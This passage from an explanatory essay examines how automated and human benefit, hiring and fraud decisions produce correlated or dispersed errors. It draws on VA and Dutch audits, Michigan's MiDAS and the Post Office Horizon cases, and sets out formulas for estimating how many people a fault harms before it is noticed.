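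But their only evidence of a question's difficulty was how the models had done on it. If all the models share a blind spot, the calculation treats the questions it affects as hard, and the correlation disappears. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 income-prediction models of one type. Analyzed on their own, these models seemed to err independently, and the correlation appeared only when other types of model were added. On the larger leaderboard, some of the similarity seemed to depend on who had built the models, which difficulty does not explain. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so the size of the correlation always depends partly on the analyst's choices.

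It makes no difference to Ruth whether her file was hard or the models shared a blind spot, but it matters a lot when comparing the models with human staff, because caseworkers might have got the hard files wrong too.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 paper by Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled each other, but people rarely received unfavourable predictions from all of them, and rewording the prompt changed some results. These findings can be consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, because one favourable prediction is enough to save a person from exclusion even if the other 49 models share the same error. A benefit claimant usually deals with one agency and one model, so a favourable prediction from a different model does not help her.

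### The missing human baseline

The best field evidence comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played computer games, and a model used their results to recommend them for the position or not. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to advance.

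Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of its applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. Reused test results may explain some of this. The vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them again for other positions, so one poor performance could count against the applicant with several employers.

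For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who heard back from none of the companies was what would be expected if each company had decided independently. This might suggest that ordinary recruitment is far less uniform than screening by a single vendor.

The experiment is an imperfect measure of human judgment, though, because some of the companies used algorithms themselves, probably from different vendors. The economists also designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Recruiters working independently would still tend to reject the same weak applicants, so algorithms may not explain the whole gap between the two datasets. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how good the real applicants were, so nobody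 can say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

In a medical study by Toups and colleagues, two dermatologists were more likely than two AI models to be right or wrong together on 656 images of skin lesions. Two of each is a very small sample. The models' results were most alike on the darkest skin, where both models failed together more often than chance would predict, a problem the dermatologists did not have.

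The models' errors may also come from people. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases across five subject areas resembled the models' before ChatGPT came out, and suggests that the models inherited these biases from their training data. Five subject areas are too few to show much, but if Spiro is right, replacing staff with a model might preserve errors the staff already shared.

None of these studies measures how alike caseworkers' errors are within one office. The insurance underwriters in *Noise* set widely different prices for identical cases, which suggests that people working from the same file can make quite different errors. But comparing colleagues' decisions reveals only the errors they don't share, so it would not have shown whether every underwriter had priced flood risk too low.

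To measure *r* for people, an agency could have independent experts establish the right answers to a set of closed claims, then give the same claims to many caseworkers and to the model. Audits of human and automated claims work can show how many errors each makes, but the agency would also need to know which errors occurred together. Until somebody runs this test, one can safely say that one model concentrates errors that many caseworkers would have spread out, but not that machines' errors are inherently more alike than people's.

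### Would more variety help?

One remedy is to divide the work among several vendors. If the agency gave a quarter of its 10,000 cases to each of four models, and the models erred independently, the standard deviation would fall from 313 to 157. A fault in one model would also affect only a quarter as many people. The models' errors would probably not be independent, so the standard deviation would fall by less.

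Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. That share was considerably higher when every firm used the same model.

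The agency could instead have a second model check the first one's decisions. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and *s* is the correlation between their errors about the same person, the probability that both are wrong is

*p² + sp(1 − p)*.

At an error rate of 2 percent, the first model makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. An independent checker would repeat only 4 of them. A checker with an *s* of 0.6 would repeat about 122, and the agency would see no disagreement on those files.

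A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models from different companies determine how 1,189 real events had ended. Their errors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76 percent, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had stated confidently. All three models used the same search results, which may have made their errors more alike, but an agency's models would also all use the same claimant's file.

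Agreement was more useful for deciding which cases needed a person. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9 percent of the time. An agency could let such cases through and send the rest to staff. At 10,000 decisions a day, though, staff would have to read about 5,300 files, and about 100 errors on which all three models agreed would still get through.

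Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper than asking several models, but it removes less error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. The random scatter in repeated answers was independent, so averaging would remove it. Averaging would not remove each model's average error on a question, and these average errors were correlated across models, at roughly 0.65 on the measures least affected by extreme values.

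A human checker may add more variety than another model would. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people with 18 models on simple test questions and found that the question types hardest for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were poor at counting objects and reading text in images. This is some reason to keep people in the process, despite Huq's evidence that human review can add errors, if they check the things models are bad at.

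Randomisation is a more radical idea. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), by Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson, argues that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, each claimant should have some chance of getting it. A lottery would stop every decision maker from choosing the same people each time. It suits job interviews or places in social housing, but not a benefit that the law says Ruth must receive, because refusing her at random would be another error.

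An agency could still randomise which model handles each claim, but that protects people only if the models disagree about them. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Multiplicity* that structural biases can lead all equally good models to rate some qualified people as risky. Switching between such models won't help those people.

Variety also makes repair more complicated. With four models, the agency needs four sets of old versions and a record of which model handled each claim. Without that record, it could not limit a batch correction to the faulty model's 2,500 cases and would have to search all 10,000 of the day's decisions for the errors. A single model is easier to search. When Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know whether some applicants were unacceptable everywhere, pymetrics ran 939 of them through 495 stored models, which no employer could have done with hundreds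 of recruiters, and found that even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations.

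## Human and automated errors in the same benefit systems

Nobody has yet tested a model and many caseworkers on the same claims, so the nearest substitute is an audit, in which inspectors reopen files, work out what should have happened and sort the mistakes by type. In 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs published two audits of benefit decisions, one covering software and the other staff. A Dutch audit covers a case in which staff made most of the errors, which their agency is still trying to repair.

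### Survivor claims decided by software

When a veteran dies of an injury or illness connected with military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents can claim a monthly payment. In 2020 the department began phasing in software that can decide these claims from start to finish. It extracts data from scanned documents, such as the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, and produces a decision, a payment and a letter. It can grant claims but not deny them, and any it can't grant go to staff. A 2022 law set out the principle that automation should not run from start to finish, but the department's lawyers read this as an aspiration, not a requirement.

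The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) drew two random samples from the roughly 8,100 claims that the software granted between September 2023 and August 2024. One sample had 80 claims for deaths involving high blood pressure, where early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes, and the other had 80 claims for deaths from other causes.

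All 160 decisions broke the rule on listing evidence. Most listed only the death certificate and left out other evidence, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse. In 145 cases the letter omitted the findings in the claimant's favour, which normally bind the department if it looks at the claim again. In 159 the explanation was shorter than the department's manual required, and in 134 an internal summary sheet had its contents in the wrong order. From these samples, the inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect.

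Few of these defects cost anyone money, because the evidence usually supported the grant. The inspectors found payment errors in nine of the 160 files. They concluded that at least 2 percent of the grants, or about 190, had led to at least $2.7 million in combined underpayments and overpayments. Their central estimates, which they thought too uncertain to feature, were 418 grants, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million.

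The wrong payments occurred because the software granted some claims for deaths unrelated to military service, failed to verify that some claimants were eligible, set wrong start dates and left out an allowance for caregivers. Errors like these are much harder to spot than the missing evidence. An inspector could have seen from a single file that the evidence list was incomplete, but would have had about a 60 percent chance of seeing no payment error in ten files opened at random.

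But even the obvious fault lasted for years. In April 2020 an analyst reported in the department's defect tracker that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office in charge considered this lawful, since the letter would mention the application, and closed the report that month. When the inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

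Later quality reviews were unlikely to reopen the question. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had read the documents correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. The checklist for claims handled by staff also covered the summary of evidence and other legal requirements. A reviewer could therefore pass an automated decision that would have failed if a caseworker had written it.

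The department disputed part of this, maintaining that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements and pointing out that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. It also complained that the inspectors had not explained why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had never concluded that such claims were more error-prone, and that the department's own quality staff had agreed with the errors they identified. The department accepted that its checklist needed work but refused to make the two checklists identical, arguing that the one for staff is meant to find "human variance that does not exist in the requirements-based automation environment".

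That argument holds for occasional lapses but not for errors in the rules. Software applies its rules the same way every time, so checking thousands of its decisions for skipped steps would waste reviewers' time. But if the rules leave something out, every decision is wrong in the same way. The department needed somebody to compare the rules with the law, which would have taken far less work than rereading the files.

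The manual was also partly to blame. Staff often wrote short explanations too. After the inspectors presented their findings in March 2025, the department stopped requiring long ones for any survivor claim. This removed a defect found in 159 of the 160 files without any change to the code.

To address the other defects, the department planned to change its new software by the end of October 2026, which should improve future letters. In their three recommendations, the inspectors did not ask it to reissue old letters or to search past grants for the other people it had paid wrongly.

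### Benefit cuts processed by staff

The department can reduce or end a veteran's disability payments if the condition has improved, if the veteran misses a required medical examination, or if an earlier decision contained a clear error. Staff handle these cases and have to send a letter explaining the reason for the proposed cut and the veteran's rights, allow 60 days for a response, and then make a final decision.

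The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) examined 229 cases closed in 2024. Inspectors estimated that staff had made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34 percent. Around 4,000 cases had a faulty letter, 2,900 had a faulty record of the veteran's disability ratings, 2,900 had the wrong effective date and 1,000 had no date for a final decision. Some had more than one error. Underpayments and overpayments totaled at least $16.9 million, and the inspectors expected at least $964,000 more each month until the department corrected the errors.

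The individual errors have little in common. The department told one veteran by letter that it was cutting benefits because a heart condition had improved, when the real reason was its own earlier mistake. That made the letter invalid, so the cut came too soon and the veteran lost about $26,600. In another case, one employee proposed a cut for a veteran with lung cancer, and a second cancelled the entry that tracked the proposal. Nobody made the final decision, and the department overpaid the veteran by about $43,000. In a third case, someone miscounted the 60 days before a cut could take effect, which cost the department about $300.

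Yet these errors were partly linked. The department's systems had no standard letter for cuts that corrected an earlier error, so local offices wrote their own templates, and an error in a template can be repeated in every letter based on it. The department also had no report listing proposed cuts without a final decision. In March 2024 its quality staff warned of an alarming number of such cases but did not follow up with the regional offices. The inspectors later picked out 20 cases from 2025 with no final decision date, and nine still had no final decision.

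By June 2026 the department had resolved 184 of the 191 errors that the review identified. That is a good rate, but the inspectors had found those errors by reading individual files. An agency can estimate from a sample that about 9,300 cases contain errors without knowing which ones, and most of those veterans were not in the sample.

The department has agreed to build an automated report of proposed cuts that have no final decision and no open tracking entry. This should find many of the abandoned cases, because the missing decisions are visible in the database. The report can't detect letters that give the wrong reason, so a person or a language model has to check each letter against the decision.

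### Why the error rates are not a contest

On the central estimates, about 15 percent of the staff's cases and 5 percent of the software's led to wrong payments. If every defect counts, the figures are 34 percent for the staff and nearly 100 percent for the software. The software's 2 percent is not comparable with the staff's 34 percent, because it is a lower bound for payment errors alone, while the 34 percent is a central estimate for all the errors the inspectors looked for.

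Neither comparison shows whether software or people are better at deciding claims, because the software and the staff did different jobs. The software completed only the claims it could grant and left the others to staff. A benefit cut takes months and can involve several people, and the letter has to be right in every detail. The inspectors also checked for different defects in the two reviews.

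The pattern of errors is more informative than the rates. Each of the software's four most common defects appeared in at least 134 of the 160 files. The most common staff error, a faulty letter, affected about 15 percent of cases, and the faults varied. A reviewer who read one automated file would have found most of what was wrong with the other 8,000, but would have learned little about the staff's other benefit cuts from reading one.

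### Tens of thousands of Dutch files

In the Netherlands, the agency UWV runs the WIA, compulsory disability insurance for employees who still can't fully work after two years of illness. Three people normally contribute to a decision. A doctor assesses what the claimant can still do. To determine whether she qualifies, a labour expert compares what she would earn if healthy with what she can still earn. A third employee then works out her former daily wage, which determines how much she gets.

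A small error at either of the last two steps can be expensive for the claimant. *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2026), a briefing for the Dutch Senate by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives examples. If UWV records a former salary of €30,000 instead of €31,200, the claimant loses €850 in the first year. In another example, a claimant can still earn €1,000 a month and would earn €1,600 if healthy, so she has lost about 37 percent of her earning capacity, just above the 35 percent needed for a benefit. If the labour expert wrongly puts her healthy wage at €1,500, the calculated loss falls to 33 percent and she gets no benefit.

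UWV made many such errors between 2020 and 2024. According to the full audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2025), mistakes in the daily wage left at least 16,385 people with too little money and at least 12,000 with too much. Those who got too little lost €2,745 on average before tax, and a few may have lost as much as €25,000. Mistakes in the healthy wage denied about 400 people a benefit and gave one to about 1,600 who did not qualify.

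The auditors traced the errors partly to weaknesses that existed before 2020. The rules were too complicated, and district offices set their own quality policies. Staff used more than ten computer systems, retyped data from one to another and did some calculations in homemade spreadsheets. During the pandemic, UWV moved many of its quality checkers to handling claims, people working from home had less chance to ask a colleague for help, and new recruits got less training. In UWV's own checks, the share of wrong assessments rose from 5 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in 2022. The auditors found the rise worrying but cautioned against comparing the years directly, because the checkers had changed and the sample had shrunk from 2,376 files to 240.

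The high error rate persisted because UWV and the ministry concentrated on cutting waiting lists, and UWV did not restore the checks after the pandemic. UWV's financial controllers warned repeatedly about the errors, but people at the agency played them down as small or administrative. An official figure that put the lawfulness of payments at almost 100 percent reassured UWV and the minister. But the figure largely excluded errors made before the reporting year, and a wage error usually dates from the start of a benefit, which may last for many years.

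One of the causes shows how a shared fault can turn into dispersed errors. Many Dutch employees have a personal budget that can include holiday pay or a year-end bonus. Before January 2022, these budgets did not show up properly in UWV's wage records because of a problem with the data that employers supplied. UWV staff asked claimants for the missing figures and processed them by hand or in their own spreadsheets, and they did not all treat the income in the same way. Correcting the data now would not undo what each staff member did to work around the problem.

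UWV has therefore had to repair the wage errors largely file by file. It decided that checking all 220,000 new benefits that might contain a mistake was unworkable, so it selected 43,000 by risk. The selection had grown to 51,000 by March 2026. In September, UWV (2026) put it at 73,000. It had cleared about 21,000 of these and expected to check the other 52,000 by hand. UWV had previously told about 13,000 of the people now due for a check that they didn't need one. Dagblad010's *UWV breidt onderzoek naar mogelijke fouten WIA-uitkeringen uit* (2026) reports that the agency widened its criteria after staff doing the first checks warned that the selection might be missing errors. UWV planned to make the first payments that autumn, about six years after the earliest mistakes.

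Many of the other errors will probably never be corrected. The Algemene Rekenkamer told the Senate that repairing them, along with the unverifiable assessments, was unworkable. UWV's normal practice also disadvantages people with unusual errors. When the agency finds a mistake in its routine lawfulness check, it considers a wider repair only if the same kind of mistake, with the same cause, occurs at least twice in the check, or if a system was at fault. Otherwise it corrects only that file. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes a claimant's chance of repair depend partly on whether the agency made the same mistake in someone else's case.

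### When one correction can cover many cases

Another repair under way at UWV shows that the people affected by an error can be easier to find when their cases share a cause. In 2024 a court ruled that the agency had to change how it calculated the daily wage for people who had gone without pay for part of the year before they fell ill. UWV estimates that it must therefore recalculate the benefits of more than 76,000 people, over twice the estimated number with ordinary wage errors. The agency can look for these people by checking wage records for gaps, but it has no common feature to search for among people whose caseworker mistyped a number.

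This supports both sides of the argument about prior proof, because a shared fault may harm more people, but dispersed errors can stay hidden permanently. Exempting human offices from prior proof would need a justification, since UWV could hardly have shown in 2020 that it could repair the errors its staff were about to make.

UWV's central data teams now establish the wage data that local staff used to work out themselves. This should reduce the number of mistakes, but if a team misreads a type of income, the same mistake may appear in offices across the country. Such a mistake would do more harm at first than separate local ones, but it would be easier to trace afterwards, provided UWV records which method the team used for each claim.

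Poor records can prevent a batch correction. In 2022, UWV's checkers could not tell whether 29 percent of the assessments they sampled were right, mostly because a doctor or labour expert had not explained the reasoning well enough. Software can easily keep complete records, but somebody has to decide to keep them. The survivor letters to claimants did not state what evidence the software had used, which is a bad sign, although the department may have had that information elsewhere.

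A batch correction also works less well when people's losses differ. Adding a missing paragraph to 8,000 letters would be easy, but a widow who had already missed her chance to challenge a start date would need someone to review her case individually. Veterans who received faulty notices before a cut need a corrected letter and another 65 days, including five for mailing, before the department can make a valid decision. In the Netherlands, back pay can count as income and force people to repay housing or childcare allowances. UWV, the ministry and the tax authority had to design a compensation scheme that avoids this, which UWV gives as one reason repairs began later than it had hoped. Individual losses have also complicated the Dutch repair of childcare benefits.

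If the model is opaque, the deployer may not be able to identify exactly whom the fault affected. It may have to search for decisions that look suspicious, much as UWV selected files by risk. Suppose the hypothetical agency has to find 3,000 wrong decisions among 300,000 this way.

If the search catches 90 percent of the wrong decisions and also flags 2 percent of the correct ones, the agency has a list of 2,700 wrong decisions and 5,940 correct ones. Fifty people reading twenty files a day each could check all 8,640 in about nine working days, compared with 300 working days for the full set. But the list would leave out 300 people whose decisions the model got wrong, and the agency might well write to tell them that their decisions were correct.

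## How soon a mass error can be noticed

A deployer can't start looking for victims until it knows there is a fault, and until then their number keeps growing. If each decision is about a different person, and the deployer stops the fault as soon as it recognises it, the exposure is

*E = d × s × t*,

where *d* is the number of decisions a day, *s* is the share of them that the fault makes wrong, and *t* is the detection delay in days. At 10,000 decisions a day, a fault that hits 3 percent of them and goes unnoticed for 60 days wrongs 18,000 people.

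Suppose the invented agency had tried its model on only 5 percent of its cases, or 500 a day, and noticed the same fault after 14 days. The exposure would be 210 people. Engineers call starting small in this way a staged release. The smaller share of cases cuts the exposure by a factor of 20, and the earlier detection cuts it by a factor of a little over four. Starting small therefore protects people even if the agency is slow to notice faults, but only until it expands. If the agency moved to full scale with the fault still in place, it would wrong another 300 people a day.

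### Looking for faults on purpose

The simplest check is for staff to pick decisions at random and work out each one afresh. Britain's data protection regulator suggests manual checks on a sample of automated decisions in draft guidance, the ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026). The chance that *m* randomly chosen decisions include at least one hit by the fault is

*1 − (1 − s)ᵐ*.

If a fault affects 3 percent of decisions, an agency that checks 99 decisions at random has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected decision. One person reading twenty files a day could check them in a working week. The agency needs about 99 files whether it makes 500 decisions a day or 10,000, because the number depends on how common the fault is. Rarer faults take more reading, and a fault that affected 0.3 percent of decisions would require 998 files.

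All this assumes that reviewers recognise the error when they see it. If they spot only half of such errors, they need 199 files instead of 99. If their checklist doesn't cover that kind of error, as happened with the evidence summaries in Veterans Affairs' automated survivor claims, they could read every file and still miss it.

A single error also isn't enough to reveal a fault. If the model makes ordinary mistakes in another 2 percent of cases, the 99 files will contain about two ordinary mistakes and three errors caused by the fault, and somebody has to notice that the three are alike. Reviewers would have to check 157 files to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least twice.

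In the testimony *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), the chief scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned Congress that AI's lack of transparency could make errors harder to detect. This is less of a problem for random review, because a reviewer can work out Ruth's benefit from her bank statements and the rules without knowing how the model reached its answer. Review is harder when the file doesn't contain the information needed to determine the right answer. For example, a lender can't tell from an application whether the person it refused would have repaid the loan.

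Such a lender could use a control group, sending some randomly chosen applicants through the old process during the same weeks and comparing the results. Suppose the benefit agency did this with 500 cases a day in each group, and the old process refused 20 percent while the faulty model refused 23 percent. Chance could easily produce that gap on a single day. The agency would need about ten days of data, or nearly 5,000 cases in each group, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Random review is much quicker because reviewers see whether a decision is wrong, whereas the comparison shows only that refusals are more common. The comparison would also miss any mistake that the old process shared, and any fault that wrongly accepted as many people as it wrongly refused.

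Monitoring for sudden shifts needs no control group. If the agency normally refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 cases a day, the fault would raise that to 2,300. If cases are independent, the daily count would typically differ from the average by only about 40, so the jump would be obvious. Real refusal numbers vary more, because of holidays and changes in the law, but somebody should still notice a jump of this size that lasted a week. This monitoring works well for a fault introduced by an update. If a model was faulty from its first day, the only baseline is the record of whatever it replaced.

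Testing every day also produces false alarms. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 60 days is 95 percent. The agency could make the test strict enough to keep the risk over the whole 60 days to 5 percent, but its control group comparison would need almost nineteen days of data instead of ten. During a 5 percent trial, those nine extra days would add about 135 people to the exposure. Statisticians have designed sequential tests that lose less time. The agency could also accept more false alarms, and it can tolerate quite a few if it responds to each one by having one person read files for a week rather than by switching the model off.

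### Waiting for people to complain

Many deployers leave error detection largely to the people affected. US health insurance has good data on how often those people speak up, though the figures don't separate refusals by software from those by staff.

In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million in-network claims, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3 percent, and the insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of those appealed. In a 2023 survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure.

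Appeals are more common, and more successful, in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to public Medicare. Its insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that the insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

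KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, appeals succeeded 67 percent of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43 percent on the marketplace. The Medicare Advantage rate is lower than in earlier data, but that doesn't necessarily mean appeals became less successful, because the new data cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

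A successful appeal may mean only that the doctor left a document out of the first request. The bigger gap in the data is the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed in 2024. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate should be lower among the unappealed refusals. But if one in ten of them was wrong, that would be about 360,000 errors, nearly as many as the 380,000 refusals overturned on appeal.

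The invented agency's fault adds 300 refusals to the usual 2,000 a day. If people appealed at the marketplace rate, appeals would rise from about six a day to seven, and nobody would notice. At the Medicare Advantage rate, they would rise from 230 to about 265, which should be noticeable within days. But appeals arrive late, and if people take a month to send them, the model will have wrongly refused about 9,000 people before the increase begins.

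The reasons appeals succeed are a better warning of a mass error than the number of appeals. If five people win because the model counted an insurance payout as earnings, that is strong evidence of a fault, even in a week with few appeals. But someone has to read all five appeals to notice the pattern.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had plenty of such evidence. Its MiDAS system began identifying fraud and assessing penalties in October 2013, often without staff involvement. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported a state audit's finding that fraud findings were confirmed in only 8 percent of appeals. The backlog of unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reported. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the system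 began making them.

Many of the accused never appealed, partly because they had not received proper notice. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, summarized the audit in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, which describes messages sent to obscure online accounts, often after a delay of six months or more.

Random review could have exposed the problem in a day. Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review found errors in 93 percent of the 22,427 automatic findings it checked. Three cases picked at random would almost certainly have included at least one wrong finding.

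Reviewers might not have recognised the error. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that staff had some part in about 28,000 further fraud findings. The agency had rechecked about half of these and reversed 47.5 percent of those it rechecked. In 72 percent of the reversals, it had originally averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then lost her job, averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 in every week that she claimed benefits. The agency averaged wages this way until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so a reviewer who followed the agency's rules would have confirmed the accusation.

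The agency eventually reviewed more than 62,000 cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, which appeals alone would have left uncorrected, and promised refunds of $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Compensation took much longer and reached fewer people. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that victims could seek damages, and the state then settled for $20 million. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the settlement covered only people who had been made to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. A court gave final approval in January 2024, and more than 3,000 people could share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, an announcement by their lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni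 & Rivers.

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

In Britain it took about twenty years to establish that a computer system was at fault. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster who ran the branch to make up the difference. Many subpostmasters rang the helpline, and some later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. Each shortfall looked like one person's carelessness or theft, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

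The law made the fault harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could hardly supply such evidence when the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Fujitsu's engineers had known about some of the bugs for years, but the people who needed that information didn't have it.

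The subpostmasters overcame this only when 555 of them sued together. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Legislation in 2024 quashed most of the convictions, and the government has paid more than £1 billion in redress.

People made the accusations in the Horizon case, based on the accounts the system kept. Deployers may also trust AI less than the Post Office trusted Horizon, since the public has learned from chatbots that computers make things up. But a deployer that answers each complaint by checking what the system recorded will repeat the Post Office's mistake with any technology.

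### Medicaid denials

Something similar may be happening in American Medicaid offices. Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied for Medicaid in August 2025. The state refused her because its computer system did not register that she was disabled, so it applied the wrong income test, according to *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026). She appealed and paid cash for her medicines for months before the state approved her in January.

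Her lawyer's organisation gets two or three calls a month about refusals in the same programme. The lawyer says she hasn't been able to get a meeting with state officials to find out what went wrong. Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem, and Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, says it found no anomalies that routinely cause such denials. They could be right, because a few unrelated mistakes would also produce two or three calls a month. The state could check by searching for people it had refused as not disabled even though its other records showed they were disabled.

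An earlier warning at least led to a change. In September 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers told a senior Michigan official that the system was automatically moving disabled people from full Medicaid into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. Deloitte changed the system in January 2025. But the state denied there had been a problem until Pradhan and colleagues produced the lobbyist's email, and it still says the change was not meant to correct system errors. A deployer that denies a fault is unlikely to look for the people it harmed.

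The enrolment figures were an ambiguous clue. The number of people in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10 percent over about four years, which is unusual because few people leave it unless they die or recover. The state's explanations included the return of eligibility checks after the pandemic and people moving to other categories. But the wrong enrolments would also appear in the figures as people moving to other categories.

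The number of people affected by a mass error can be large or unknown. System errors removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid in Texas, according to a GAO report cited by KFF Health News. In a Florida lawsuit, a witness said Deloitte had fixed a defect that may have ended new mothers' coverage, but he did not know how many cases it had affected, KFF Health News reported. Lawyers in Florida often restore a client's coverage by contacting the state agency's top lawyer, but most residents don't know about this option. In Tennessee, claimants sued in 2020, and four years later a federal judge ruled that the state had illegally denied benefits to thousands of people because of programming and data errors, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands*.

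### Mixed signals at Veterans Affairs

Before employees told Hogan about mistakes by Veterans Affairs' claims tool, a member of Congress had passed on similar reports from staff in July 2026, according to *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). Another member told a hearing that veterans' representatives in her district were seeing faster decisions but had the impression that errors were increasing (Government Executive, 2026). However, the department says its claims accuracy has reached 94.02 percent, the highest 12-month figure in two years, according to MeriTalk.

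Both accounts could be true. A fault that hit one claim in 200 would lower the accuracy rate by at most half a percentage point, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide that. At the hearing, a department official said that staff can find information that seems to be missing from the tool. But staff will only look if they suspect that something is missing. The department could check for omissions by having experienced staff search the original records for a random sample of claims prepared with the tool.

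### What a deployer could show beforehand

In a fire drill with planted faults, an independent tester should run the test copy on old claims without telling the reviewers what the faults are or when they start. Some faults should be there from the first day, because monitoring for sudden shifts would miss them. Some should affect only a small group of people.

The test should also cover complaints, since much of the evidence in Michigan and at the Post Office came from the people affected. The tester could have a dozen callers report problems with the same hidden cause to different members of staff over several weeks, and see whether anybody connects them. The deployer would have to find each fault within a set time, and the tester would publish any the deployer missed.

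Passing such a test is limited evidence that a deployer will notice real faults. A deployer that finds all ten planted faults might still miss a quarter of faults in the long run, because one that finds only 74 percent of them has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. To show with 95 percent confidence that it finds at least 95 percent of faults, it would need to find 59 planted faults in a row. The test also covers only the faults that the tester thinks to plant, and a tester in Michigan in 2013 might well have left out wage averaging, which the agency considered normal practice.

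The time the deployer takes to find faults could still help to determine how many decisions it may automate. If it can repair *C* cases within an acceptable time, the exposure formula gives a limit of

*d = C / (s × t)*

decisions a day. With the capacity to repair 3,000 cases, a 3 percent fault and a detection delay of 14 days, the limit is about 7,100. To run its model on all 10,000 daily cases, the invented agency would have to find such a fault within ten days or increase its capacity to 4,200 repairs.

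## What software rollback can and cannot undo

Once the invented agency knows that its model misreads insurance payouts, it has to stop the model and then undo the decisions already made about people like Ruth. Software engineers have become good at stopping faults, but undoing decisions is much harder. A deployer that can restore its old software in an hour may still need months to restore people's benefits.

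### Returning to an earlier version

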